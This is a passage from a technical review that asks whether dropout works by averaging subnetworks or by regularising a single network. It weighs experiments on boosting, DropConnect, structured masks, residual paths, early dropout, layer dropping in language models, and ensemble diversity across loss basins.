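Averaging seemed to do better on language modelling. Melis and colleagues suspected this was because averaging flattens the predicted probabilities, which helps with rare words. On the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, averaging improved the NLL for words seen fewer than 20 times from 9.20 to 8.97, and worsened it for the most common words from 1.58 to 1.68. Dividing the logits by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax can also flatten the probabilities, without any masks. The table gives test perplexity, the exponential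 of the average NLL per word, with and without a tuned temperature.

| Prediction method | Penn Treebank | Penn Treebank, tuned | Wikitext-2 | Wikitext-2, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled network | 58.6 | 56.0 | 65.9 | 64.5 |
| Arithmetic mean, training dropout rate | 56.5 | 56.3 | 65.5 | 64.9 |
| Arithmetic mean, 0.8 × that rate | 55.3 | 55.3 | 63.7 | 63.7 |

With a tuned temperature, the scaled network slightly outperforms averaging at the training dropout rate. Averaging at a lower dropout rate still does better, but by less than one point. Melis and colleagues conclude that dropout mainly trains the scaled network itself, and that treating this network as a substitute for an average is misleading. Their results suggest that averaging over masks adds little on these tasks beyond a smoothing that a single network can match with little computation.

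### Subnetworks with weights of their own

In their second experiment, Warde-Farley and colleagues used larger networks on all ten MNIST digits. They trained 50 dropout networks with different hyperparameters and chose the one with the lowest validation error, which had a test error of 1.06%. They then trained 360 networks with the same hyperparameters. Each had its own random starting weights, its own resample of the training data and one random mask that stayed fixed through training and testing. These networks therefore had the same kinds of architecture as dropout's subnetworks but shared no weights.

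Averaging the predictions of all 360 networks with a geometric mean gave a test error of 1.66%, or 166 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, against 106 for the dropout network. Even dropout networks with poorly tuned hyperparameters had much lower error than the average. Srivastava and colleagues reported 1.60% for a single network without dropout, though with a different architecture.

Removing the weight sharing raised the error by more than half. If dropout were useful only as a way to train an ensemble with little computation, the error should have fallen, because separate members make less correlated errors. The natural explanation is that sharing itself regularises. A shared weight has to work in a huge number of subnetworks, which constrains it far more than training in one. The members with separate weights lacked this constraint, and each small network had to learn the task alone.

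Warde-Farley and colleagues name two confounds. The first, which is probably minor, is that 360 members are very few compared with dropout's exponential number of subnetworks. By the variance formula for averages, 360 members with a correlation of 0.5 come within 0.3% of the variance of an infinite ensemble. The formula is for squared error, but it gives little reason to expect that more members would close a gap of 0.6 points.

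The other, more serious confound is that they chose the hyperparameters for networks trained with dropout, and the best settings for a small network with a fixed mask may be quite different. They stopped training each member at its own best validation error, which helps only partly. Tuning hundreds of networks separately would have taken a lot of computation, which they note dropout avoids.

They do not mention the resampling, which probably also hurt accuracy. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015) compared ensembles of four or five image classifiers with and without resampling. When the members also had different starting weights, as in the MNIST experiment, resampling lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 79.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.5% to 61.7% on CIFAR-100. Training on a smaller set without duplicates reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy by a similar amount, so the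 loss of distinct examples seems to be the main cause. *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* (Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran, 2020) found that resampling gave no benefit over simpler baselines even after adjusting for the number of distinct examples. Resampling is unlikely to explain the whole 57% gap on MNIST, since it raised the ensemble's error rate by 6% to 14% in relative terms across the four comparisons by Lee and colleagues, although the datasets differ.

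Lee and colleagues also give some evidence that sharing can help in larger networks. They trained ensembles whose members share their first layers and then split into separate branches. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, an ensemble of four networks of one design reached 64.1% accuracy without sharing and about 65.5% with it. Each branch was also 2 to 3 points more accurate than a separately trained member. With another design, sharing only the first layer made almost no difference (59.6% against 59.5%), and sharing five convolutional layers reduced accuracy to 55.3%, below that of a single network. So sharing can regularise a large network too, but sharing too many layers removes the benefit of an ensemble.

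The effect on uncertainty estimates may be worse. *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) argues that dropout's predictions are too correlated because training allows every combination of weights, which makes the subnetworks more alike. Separate subnetworks can also do better than 1.66%, since later methods have trained some that match deep ensembles.

### The same masks with a different objective

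The third experiment was meant to test whether dropout is only a way of adding noise. Warde-Farley and colleagues designed a method called dropout boosting, which draws exactly the same masks as dropout but optimises the performance of the whole ensemble instead of that of each subnetwork. Let p_m(y) be the probability that the subnetwork with mask m gives to the correct class y, let N be the number of masks, and let p_ens be the normalised geometric mean of all the subnetworks' predictions. The two methods maximise

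Dropout: (1/N) Σ_m log p_m(y)

Dropout boosting: log p_ens(y)

The boosting objective is never lower than the dropout objective, and the difference is the measure of disagreement described earlier (0.094 in the softmax example). One can therefore interpret dropout as maximising the ensemble's log-probability minus a penalty on disagreement. This is awkward for the strong form of the ensemble claim, because a method for building a good ensemble would not normally penalise disagreement.

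In a softmax classifier, the signal that adjusts a logit at each training step is the target (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others) minus a predicted probability. The change in objective replaces the current subnetwork's probability, used in dropout, with the ensemble's, used in dropout boosting. The table shows the signal for class A, the correct class in the softmax example.

| Inputs kept | Subnetwork's probability of class A | Signal with dropout | Signal with boosting |
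|---|---|---|---|
| second only | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.182 |
| first only | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.182 |
| both | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.182 |

Dropout gives a large correction to a subnetwork that predicts badly, even if the ensemble as a whole is right, while boosting gives every subnetwork the same correction. Averaged over all four masks, dropout raises the first weight (currently 2) by 0.042 and the second (currently 1) by 0.079, per unit of step size. Boosting raises both by 0.091. Dropout tends to even out the two weights, as expected from the penalty account.

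Warde-Farley and colleagues approximated p_ens by weight scaling and updated only the current subnetwork's weights at each step. Their printed update rule has a plus sign where their objective requires a minus. This is probably a misprint, since the correct sign would explain why their results were so close to those of ordinary training.

They reused the 50 hyperparameter settings from the MNIST search and trained one network per setting with boosting and another with ordinary gradient descent. Dropout consistently beat ordinary training. There was no significant difference between boosting and ordinary training (Wilcoxon test, p > 0.7), although a few of the boosted networks did very well.

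### Does the result support averaging?

Warde-Farley and colleagues compared dropout with dropout boosting, which uses the same noise but optimises the ensemble's joint likelihood. If dropout helped only by making the network robust to noise, boosting should help too. If dropout trains an ensemble, boosting should overfit, because the ensemble is huge and its members are not particularly weak. Boosting did not help, and they took this as support for the ensemble view.

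The failure of boosting does show that random masks are not enough by themselves. But networks trained with dropout and with boosting predict in the same way, with one pass and scaled weights, so averaging at test time cannot explain why their results differ. They differ in their training objective, and the penalty account also predicts that boosting will fail. For a single softmax layer the prediction is exact. Averaged over masks, the boosting update is the ordinary gradient for the scaled network, which in the example is 0.5 × 0.182 = 0.091 for each weight. Boosting removes both the requirement that each subnetwork predict well alone and the regularising penalty. With hidden layers the match is only approximate, but it is still unsurprising that boosting behaved like training without dropout.

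Real ensembles show the same pattern, which gives the analogy some support. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, trained ensembles of eight architectures on ImageNet, both independently and with a single loss on the averaged prediction. Independent training performed better in every case, by between 4 and 14 percentage points. They attribute this to members shifting their predictions in opposite directions. If two members both predict 0.9, joint training can move them to 1.9 and −0.1, which leaves the average unchanged but makes them look very diverse. In their regression experiments, removing these constant shifts typically eliminated about half of the diversity of the jointly trained ensembles, and dropping some members at test time sharply increased the error.

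This dependence between members closely resembles the co-adaptation of units that dropout is supposed to prevent. The co-adaptation explanation therefore accounts for the failure of boosting at least as well as averaging does.

Training with an ensemble-level objective sometimes works better than training the members independently. Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, blended the independent and joint objectives in different proportions. With 256 tiny networks of four hidden units each, independent training had an error of 16.3% on a dataset of clothing images, while a blend with 95% weight on the joint objective reached 10.3%, almost as good as a single network with the same number of parameters. For four large networks on CIFAR-100, independent training did better, with an error of 17.8% compared with 22.1% for joint training. Boosting might therefore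 do better in networks whose subnetworks are very weak, a case the MNIST experiment did not test.

A partial move towards the ensemble objective has even improved dropout in a large network. In *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks by Noise*, Noh, You and colleagues (2017) drew several masks for each training example and maximised the logarithm of the average probability that the subnetworks gave to the correct class. With one mask this is ordinary dropout, and as the number of masks grows it approaches an ensemble objective that uses an arithmetic mean. On a 28-layer image classifier, eight masks reduced the error from 3.88% to 3.55% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.12% to 17.63% on CIFAR-100. Training ordinary dropout for four times as many steps made it worse, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. This result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that optimising the ensemble destroys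 dropout's benefit.

The noise may matter more than the 2013 experiment suggests. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (2020) separates dropout's change to the objective from the randomness of its gradients by averaging the dropout loss over several masks. This reduces the randomness but leaves the objective the same. In the paper's language-modelling tests, the randomness contributed to dropout's benefit at test time. *Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets* (2026) connects dropout to random gradient masking in the limit of large residual networks, whose layers add their outputs to their inputs. Dropout boosting closely resembles gradient masking, because its error signal comes from the whole ensemble and the mask determines which weights to update. The gap between dropout and boosting on MNIST may therefore be smaller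 in very large residual networks.

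## Dropping connections, channels and layers, and when in training to do it

Dropout masks single units, but a mask can also remove single weights, patches of an image classifier's internal representation, or whole layers. These variants change the number of subnetworks and how much they overlap, so comparing them helps test whether either matters. Another test is to vary when in training the masks are used. If dropout helps because the finished network averages many good subnetworks, the masks should matter most near the end of training, when the weights settle at their final values.

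### Masks on single weights

DropConnect, introduced in 2013, multiplies each weight by its own random zero or one. *PerNodeDrop* (Omathil, 2025) gives the layer's output as x(W ⊙ M), where x is the input, W the weight matrix and M a matrix of independent zeros and ones that multiplies W entry by entry. Dropout on the lower layer instead uses the same zero or one for all the weights leaving a unit. Between two layers of 1,000 units, dropout on the lower layer has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible masks and DropConnect has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

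These extra subnetworks may make no difference to what the network learns. In linear regression with several outputs, the expected squared error is a sum over the outputs, and for each output both methods switch off the inputs independently of one another with the same probability. The expected loss, including its penalty on squared weights, is therefore identical, and only the random variation around it differs. The equivalence is not exact in networks with hidden layers, but it is a good reason not to treat the number of subnetworks as a measure of how much averaging takes place.

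DropConnect's subnetworks are also larger and overlap more than dropout's. With a keep probability of 0.5, each DropConnect subnetwork has half of the weights and shares half of those with any other subnetwork. With dropout on both layers, both fractions are a quarter. Omathil notes that DropConnect often uses one mask for a whole mini-batch, whereas dropout draws one per example. Each DropConnect step then trains a single subnetwork on the whole batch, which is slightly closer to ordinary ensemble training, but that subnetwork is still trained for only one step.

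### Blocks, channels and layers in image classifiers

A convolutional network, the standard image classifier of the 2010s, arranges the units of each layer into channels. A channel is a grid that records where in the image some pattern occurs. Neighbouring units in the grid carry similar information, so removing one at random loses little.

Zhang and colleagues blamed this leakage for the poor calibration of MC dropout in such networks. Their argument combines the earlier identity for ensemble error and ambiguity with a second way of splitting the squared error, in which a squared version of calibration error is one part. The result is

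Calibration error = average member error − ambiguity + Var(E[y | H]) − Var(y)

Here H is the ensemble's predicted probability and y is the true label, 0 or 1. Var(E[y | H]) measures how well the predictions separate the two classes, and Var(y) does not depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, at a fixed average member error, greater diversity reduces calibration error. This conclusion needs another assumption, because greater diversity could instead improve class separation and leave calibration unchanged.

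They tested the idea with residual networks. DropBlock removes 3 × 3 patches of units, DropChannel removes whole channels, and DropLayer removes whole residual blocks. The table gives inter-rater agreement κ (lower means more diverse) for five members at a drop rate (one minus the keep probability) of 0.1. It also gives ECE at each method's best drop rate, using 30 masks per prediction, or five networks for the deep ensemble.

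| Method | κ, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10 | κ, CIFAR-100 | ECE, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.696 | 1.60% | 0.790 | 9.29% |
| DropBlock | 0.568 | 0.85% | 0.708 | 5.45% |
| DropChannel | 0.615 | 0.89% | 0.690 | 3.64% |
| DropLayer | 0.512 | 1.35% | 0.720 | 3.08% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.586 | 1.47% | 0.660 | 5.00% |

On both datasets, every coarser mask gave more diverse subnetworks and better calibration than ordinary dropout. On CIFAR-10, two of the methods were even more diverse than the deep ensemble. This is the best evidence so far that masks can produce subnetworks that differ as much as separately trained networks.

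But diversity does not explain the differences between the methods very well. DropLayer and DropBlock used the same drop rate on CIFAR-10, and DropLayer was more diverse but worse calibrated. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, DropLayer had the least diverse subnetworks (κ of 0.746, against 0.723 for dropout) and the lowest ECE (0.53%, against 1.00%). The diversity also reduced accuracy. Averaging improved the accuracy of the structured methods on CIFAR-10 by more than it improved the deep ensemble's, yet the deep ensemble was still more accurate, at 95.2% against 94.1% for DropLayer, so the individual subnetworks must have been weaker than the ensemble's separately trained networks.

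### The paths of a residual network

DropLayer is a variant of stochastic depth, a 2016 method that randomly skips residual blocks during training but uses all of them at test time. A block with input x outputs x + f(x), where f is the block's own layers, so the input passes through unchanged when the mask removes f. A network with 54 blocks has 2⁵⁴ possible subnetworks, about 1.8 × 10¹⁶.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, argued that a residual network resembles an ensemble even when it trains without masks. A linear example shows the idea. Suppose each of three blocks multiplies its input by 0.1 and adds the result to the input. The network then multiplies its input by 1.1³ = 1.331, which can be expanded as

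1 + (3 × 0.1) + (3 × 0.01) + 0.001

Each of the eight terms is a path. One path skips every block, three go through one block, three go through two, and one goes through all three. In general, n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. Deleting one block removes half of the paths, and in this example the remaining ones sum to 1.1² = 1.21.

Veit and colleagues deleted blocks from a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks after training it normally on CIFAR-10. Deleting any single block made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where deletion had a modest effect. In a 15-layer network without skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. When they deleted more blocks from the residual network, or swapped more random pairs of blocks, the error rose smoothly. They took this as a sign of ensemble behaviour, since an ensemble's performance also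 changes smoothly with the number of members.

However, the error increased too much for an ensemble of interchangeable members. Deleting 10 blocks raised it from about 6% to around 20%, even though 2⁴⁴ paths, or 18 trillion, remained. By the variance formula for averages, an ensemble reduced from 2⁵⁴ equally good members to 2⁴⁴ would perform almost exactly as before. The deleted blocks must have contributed something that the remaining paths could not replace.

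The paths through a residual network are not predictors in the way ensemble members are. Each is a term in a sum, and training never requires any one of them to classify an image by itself. When the blocks are nonlinear, the output can't even be split into one term per path, because each block processes the combined output of the blocks before it. Veit and colleagues acknowledge that residual networks are not strict ensembles, and that one can also expand an ordinary network into paths through its individual units. "Behaves like an ensemble" here means that one trained function tolerates the loss of some of its parts, not that it averages away the errors of separately trained functions.

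They also measured how much gradient reaches the first layer along paths of each length, and found that almost all of it comes from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch, so that most paths were short. This procedure is itself a form of stochastic depth, and its error of 5.96% was not significantly different from the 6.10% of the full network trained in the ordinary way. Standard stochastic depth also made a network only slightly more robust to losing blocks. The tolerance for losing blocks seems to come mostly from the skip connections, so it is not evidence about what random masks do.

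Two other papers gave the path view weak support. In *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, against 6.37% to 6.61% for 110-layer networks with the same number of parameters. The paper presents this as support for the ensemble hypothesis, but it could simply mean that width can replace depth. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) describes an ensemble whose effective capacity changes during training, typically through a scaling factor in batch normalisation (which standardises each layer's values). Members that depend on a shared, learned scaling factor are hard to regard as separate models.

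### What averaging and regularisation predict about timing

If dropout works by averaging subnetworks, it should help even when data are plentiful, because averaging separately trained networks improves accuracy even on large datasets such as ImageNet. It should also need masks late in training, so that the final weights suit many subnetworks at once. The first prediction is less firm, because a defender of this view could reply that subnetworks are smaller than the full network, and that this lowers accuracy more than averaging raises it when the full network is already too small for its data.

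On the regularisation view, dropout should help a network that would otherwise overfit, such as one that sees the same examples many times, and hurt one that would not, such as one that sees only new examples. Neither this view nor the ensemble view predicts that brief dropout at the start of training would help a network fit its training data better.

### Early and late dropout

In *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet. They used dropout for ViT-T, a small model that underfits this dataset, and stochastic depth for ViT-B, a larger model that overfits it.

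| Model | When the masks were on | Accuracy | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | never | 73.9% | 3.443 |
| ViT-T | throughout | 67.9% | 3.885 |
| ViT-T | early only | 74.3% | 3.394 |
| ViT-B | never | 77.0% | 2.255 |
| ViT-B | throughout | 81.6% | 2.817 |
| ViT-B | after the first 50 epochs | 82.3% | 2.808 |

The largest differences in the table are those the regularisation view predicts. Using masks throughout training made the small model 6 points worse and the large one 4.6 points better. Early dropout gave a gain of only 0.4 points, but the average standard deviation across random seeds was 0.14 points, and other architectures also showed small gains. The gain persisted when dropout lasted anywhere from 5 to 300 of the 600 epochs. Early dropout did not help ViT-B.

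Averaging cannot easily explain the gain, because the rest of the training run uses no masks and so does not train the subnetworks to stay accurate. Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradients.

1. At a given point in training, they computed the gradients for a set of random mini-batches.
2. They measured how far apart each pair of gradients points, as half of one minus the cosine of the angle between them. This is 0 for identical directions and 0.5 for perpendicular ones.
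3. They also measured the distance from each mini-batch gradient to the gradient over the whole training set, computed with dropout off.

For roughly the first 1,000 steps, dropout reduced both distances. After that, it increased the distance to the whole-dataset gradient. The proposed explanation is that early in training, a random batch can move the network in an unrepresentative direction, and dropout reduces this effect. If so, early dropout should help less with larger batches, whose gradients are already closer to the whole-dataset gradient. In a test of this, the benefit largely disappeared when the batch size rose from 4,096 to 8,192.

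The evidence for language models is less favourable. In *STLM Engineering Report*, Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024) trained models with fewer than 100 million parameters on a large web-text dataset. Perplexity was 2.29 without dropout, 2.34 with constant dropout, and 2.26 when the drop rate fell linearly to zero over the first 5,000 of 30,000 steps. Stopping dropout abruptly at step 5,000 gave 2.33, worse than no dropout. On a small dataset, Simple English Wikipedia, constant dropout reduced perplexity from 2.26 to 1.88, a much larger effect, as expected if dropout acts as a regulariser.

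Hillier and colleagues also found that dropout increased the variance of gradient directions, and took this as evidence against Liu and colleagues' explanation. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the formula Hillier and colleagues printed averages a quantity labelled only "cosine". If that is the cosine itself rather than one minus the cosine, a higher value means more consistent gradients. Either way, Liu and colleagues' explanation is not well established for language models.

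### Language models that see their data once

Large language models typically train on so much text that they process most of it only once. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested dropout in this setting, at rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. They trained BERT, which predicts missing words, and two sizes of Pythia (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters), which predicts the next word. For Pythia, they also tried using dropout for only the first 35% of training.

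The models without dropout did best, with a lower loss, more accurate judgments of grammaticality, better question answering after further training and a marginal gain on a test of logical inference. Higher drop rates did more damage. Early dropout was also worse than none, even though the batches were small (32 sequences for the smaller Pythia and 4 for the larger) and the gradient explanation predicts the most benefit with small batches. Given the results of Hillier and colleagues, stopping dropout abruptly may be part of the reason, but Liu and colleagues had found that a constant early rate works about as well as a declining one in vision models.

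Dropout may also have made facts harder to edit. Liu, Bauer and Manning changed facts stored in BERT with two editing methods. One succeeded more often on models trained without dropout, and the other showed no difference. They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact. This fits the view that dropout discourages co-adaptation, but this redundancy would be a drawback for a model that has no overfitting to prevent.

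The benefit of layer dropping also depends on repeating the data. Gains were reported for an earlier method that skips layers of BERT, but its training went through the data 186 times. *No Train No Gain* (2023) found no advantage when BERT was trained on a single pass through its data, though layer dropping did prevent overfitting over several passes. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had already proposed using no dropout in the first pass and increasing it as the data repeat.

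### When the data repeat

Developers now often repeat training text because they are running short of new text, so the other half of the regularisation prediction matters in practice. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 46.8% without dropout and 51.3% with a drop rate of 0.1 in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5, without dropout, gave 50.0%. This gain was about 70% as large as dropout's, although weight decay involves no masks or subnetworks.

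*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the total number of training tokens fixed and reduced the number of distinct ones, so that each token appeared between 1 and 1,024 times. It compared dense transformers with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small feed-forward networks, or experts, and use only a few of them for each token. For models with 80 million active parameters, going from 1 to 32 repetitions raised the average held-out loss from 4.81 to 5.48 in the dense model and from 4.46 to 6.32 in a mixture of experts.

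High drop rates hurt performance when the training data was repeated only a few times, but greatly reduced the damage from heavy repetition, as expected if masking acts as a regulariser. With strong masking, the mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones even after more than 64 repetitions, though nothing fully matched training on new data. Masks that removed the whole feed-forward output for a token hurt performance less than ordinary dropout at low repetition and worked about as well at high repetition.

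In these experiments, weight decay between 0.05 and 0.4 had no effect beyond noise, which seems to conflict with the gain that Gao and colleagues found. The range may be too low, since Jha and colleagues cite another 2026 result in which a tenfold increase in weight decay greatly reduced overfitting. Ordinary weight decay may also be a poor substitute for dropout's penalty, which depends on the inputs as well as the weights. Jha and colleagues offer a more specific mechanism, that dropout makes models rely less on any single expert. When they removed one expert at a time from trained models, the loss rose less in those trained with dropout, at every repetition rate.

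### Dropping layers in large transformers

The strongest recent case for masks in single-pass training involves dropping whole layers. In *Don't Drop Dropout*, Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) ran more than 2,400 training experiments on language models with 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters. A drop rate of 0.1 initially raised the validation loss by 3.2% in the smallest model and 2.8% in one with 503 million parameters. When they instead used higher drop rates in deeper layers and lowered the rates over the course of training, models reached a similar or lower loss in the same number of steps and used up to 25% less compute, because skipped layers are not run.

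*Dropout Universality* (Fernandez Sarmiento, 2026) recommends the opposite distribution for dropout on units, with most of it near the input. The argument is that when the same input goes through a deep, untrained network twice with independent masks, the two sets of activations drift apart from layer to layer until their correlation settles below 1. For rectified linear units without biases, the theory gives a correlation of about 0.90 at a drop rate of 1% and 0.63 at 10%. Early masks disturb more of the layers that follow, so they should regularise more of the network. In experiments on images, speech and financial data, moving dropout towards the input helped simple feed-forward networks most consistently and transformers less. This may not conflict with the advice of Elhoushi and colleagues, who were trying to save compute when the network runs on new data, while Fernandez Sarmiento was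 trying to reduce overfitting.

Elhoushi and colleagues also found that models trained with layer dropout lose less accuracy when they skip layers or stop before the last one, and that the average drop rate during training predicts how well they tolerate this. A shallow version of the model can therefore draft text quickly while the full model checks it, which made generation up to 1.5 times faster with negligible loss of accuracy. This method runs one subnetwork in place of the full network and, unlike an ensemble, does not average predictions across subnetworks.

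## How differently the subnetworks predict

Averaging several subnetworks is worth the computation only if they predict well and make different mistakes, whereas a model that drafts text with some of its layers switched off needs only one subnetwork that predicts well. Zhang and colleagues found that structured masks can produce subnetworks that make different mistakes in image classifiers, with some loss of accuracy. Fort and colleagues more directly compared variants sampled around one trained network with separately trained networks. The separately trained networks combined diversity and accuracy better on every dataset tested. The researchers' explanation, that separate training runs reach different regions of low loss, has since needed more qualification than their measurements.

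### Sampling around one trained network

Fort and colleagues trained three image classifiers on CIFAR-10: a small convolutional network with a test accuracy of 64%, a medium one with 71%, and ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, with 90%. They also used ResNet20 on CIFAR-100 and a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. For each architecture they trained several networks from different random starting weights. They then generated variants of a finished network in four ways:

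- Dropout: they picked a keep probability at random, applied a random mask to the trained network and recorded its predictions, and repeated this many times.
- Random directions: they moved all the weights some distance in a random direction.
- Independent noise: they measured how much each weight had varied over the last steps of training and redrew each weight separately from a matching normal distribution.
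- Correlated noise: they redrew the weights jointly, along the few directions in which the whole set had varied most.

Networks with different starting weights had nearly perpendicular weight vectors after training, and their predictions differed much more than those of checkpoints saved during a single run. On a two-dimensional map that places networks with similar predictions close together, all four kinds of variant stayed near the network they came from.

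### Accuracy and diversity on one plot

Fort and colleagues plotted each variant's accuracy against the measure introduced earlier, disagreement with the reference network divided by the variant's own error rate. They also worked out how much disagreement is possible at a given accuracy.

The upper limit assumes that the two networks' errors are unrelated. Let the reference network have accuracy a*, the other network accuracy a, and let there be C classes. The networks disagree if exactly one of them is right, or if both are wrong and choose different wrong classes:

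d = (1 − a*)·a + (1 − a)·a* + (1 − a*)(1 − a)·(C − 2)/(C − 1)

For two networks that are each 90% accurate on ten classes, this gives 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 × 8/9 = 0.189. Dividing by the error rate of 0.1 gives 1.89.

The lower limit describes a variant that merely copies the reference network's answers and changes some of them at random:

d = (C − 1)(a* − a)/(C·a* − 1)

If the reference is 90% accurate and the variant 80%, the lower limit on their disagreement is 0.113, or 0.56 after division by the variant's error rate of 0.2. The upper limit is 0.278, or 1.39 after the same division. When the two accuracies are equal, the lower limit is zero, so a variant at the lower limit can disagree with the reference only by being less accurate.

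With dropout and the other three methods, accuracy fell as disagreement rose, along curves of this general kind. The variants did a little better than random copying errors would. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-100, the best-fitting curve was one in which wrong answers change more readily than right ones. Separately trained networks disagreed more at a given accuracy, and this advantage grew with harder datasets and more powerful networks. They still fell short of the upper limit, as expected for networks that share a training set.

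Fort and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 with photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. The members of an ensemble should disagree on these images, since none was trained on the right class. The Jensen-Shannon divergence among five predictors was 0.384 for separately trained networks and 0.153 for checkpoints from one run. It was 0.155 for random directions, 0.087 for correlated noise and 0.034 for independent noise. These results include no figure for dropout, so they are only indirect evidence about masks. The formula printed with them sums over the five predictors instead of averaging, so it is safer to compare the values with one another than with divergences from other papers.

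The set-up probably understates what dropout can do. The two convolutional networks trained with a drop rate of only 0.1, and the descriptions of the residual networks mention no dropout. The masks for the plot were sampled after training, at random keep probabilities, so many of the subnetworks were much smaller than any used in training. A network trained at a keep probability of 0.5 would presumably have more accurate subnetworks at 0.5. It is unclear whether they would also be more diverse, since dropout training discourages subnetworks from specialising.

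Two comparisons from 2025 broadly agree with the plot. In the one-dimensional regression tests of *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025), the variance of MC dropout stayed about the same inside gaps in the training data, where it should have grown. Networks trained from different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) differed more there, and combining several MC dropout networks also produced the expected increase. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) reports that predictions varied about 65% more across a deep ensemble than across MC dropout samples. But MC dropout's variation was the better guide to cases on which the true labels disagreed, with a correlation of 0.35 against 0.16 for the ensemble.

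### What a basin is

The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape with one horizontal dimension for each weight. Two networks share a basin if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights, a property called linear mode connectivity. Researchers test for it by measuring the loss of networks whose weights are weighted averages of the two sets. The barrier between the two networks is the largest rise in loss along the line above the level expected from the endpoints.

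Fort and colleagues suggested that deep ensembles work because their members reach different basins, whereas methods such as MC dropout stay in one. Curved paths of low loss connect separately trained networks, so the basins are not completely isolated. Along one such path, accuracy stayed fairly constant while the predictions changed, so networks with equal loss can still predict differently.

Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, measured how far separately trained networks are from sharing a basin. They took five ResNet20 networks with an average accuracy of 93% on CIFAR-10 and drew random weighted averages of their weights. The resulting networks were 72 points less accurate on average, at about 21%.

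Dropout's subnetworks behave very differently under the same treatment. If dropout masks the inputs of each layer, weight scaling sets every weight to exactly its average over all the subnetworks. In most of the tests described earlier, the scaled network predicted about as well as the average of the subnetworks' predictions, or better. This strongly suggests that most of the subnetworks lie in one basin, though it does not rule out a barrier between two particular subnetworks.

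Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections moves a network to another point in the loss landscape without changing any prediction. Separately trained networks could therefore, in principle, be near-copies of one another with their units in a different order. Lion and colleagues tested this by reordering the units of each network to match the others as closely as possible. After reordering, averaging the weights still lowered accuracy by 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 41 points on CIFAR-100, where the drop without reordering was 68 points. Their matching algorithm may have missed better orderings, so the test is not conclusive.

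### Ensembles confined to one basin

If diversity requires separate basins, an ensemble restricted to a single basin should gain little from averaging. Lion and colleagues built such ensembles using an earlier finding that copies of a network made after an early point in training end up in the same basin, even if they see the remaining examples in different orders.

1. Train one network for the first part of its run. This was 10 of 110 passes through the data on CIFAR-10, 40 of 190 on CIFAR-100, and 30 of 130 on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs.
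2. Make five copies and train each to the end with its own order of examples.
3. Average the five sets of predictions.

Averaging the weights of these networks lowered accuracy by at most 0.14 points, so they shared a basin. A second version used distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's predicted probabilities. Each copy started from the same early checkpoint, but its loss put 80% of the weight on imitating one member of a separately trained deep ensemble and 20% on the correct labels. As a control, Lion and colleagues applied the same loss to an ordinary deep ensemble. The table gives the accuracy of each ensemble and, in brackets, its gain over the average accuracy of its members.

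| Five ResNet20 networks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 94.43% (+1.42) | 78.15% (+4.71) | 62.85% (+7.49) |
| One basin | 94.17% (+1.02) | 75.92% (+2.39) | 59.83% (+4.03) |
| One basin, distilled | 94.46% (+0.79) | 77.56% (+2.23) | 62.61% (+3.92) |
| Deep ensemble, distilled | 94.45% (+0.91) | 78.42% (+3.22) | 63.29% (+4.64) |

Without distillation, the single-basin ensemble nearly matched the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10 but was 2 to 3 points worse on the harder datasets. Its members were individually about as accurate as separately trained networks, so it did worse because they were more similar to each other. Averaging them still gave slightly more than half of the deep ensemble's gain on the harder datasets and over 70% of it on CIFAR-10, which suggests that one basin contains a fair amount of useful diversity.

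Distillation closed most of the remaining gap. Lion and colleagues conclude that the diversity within one basin is in principle enough to match an ensemble that spans several. That conclusion is less clear-cut because distillation did not increase the gain from averaging. On CIFAR-100 the average member improved by 1.8 points and the ensemble by 1.6, so better members account for all of the improvement.

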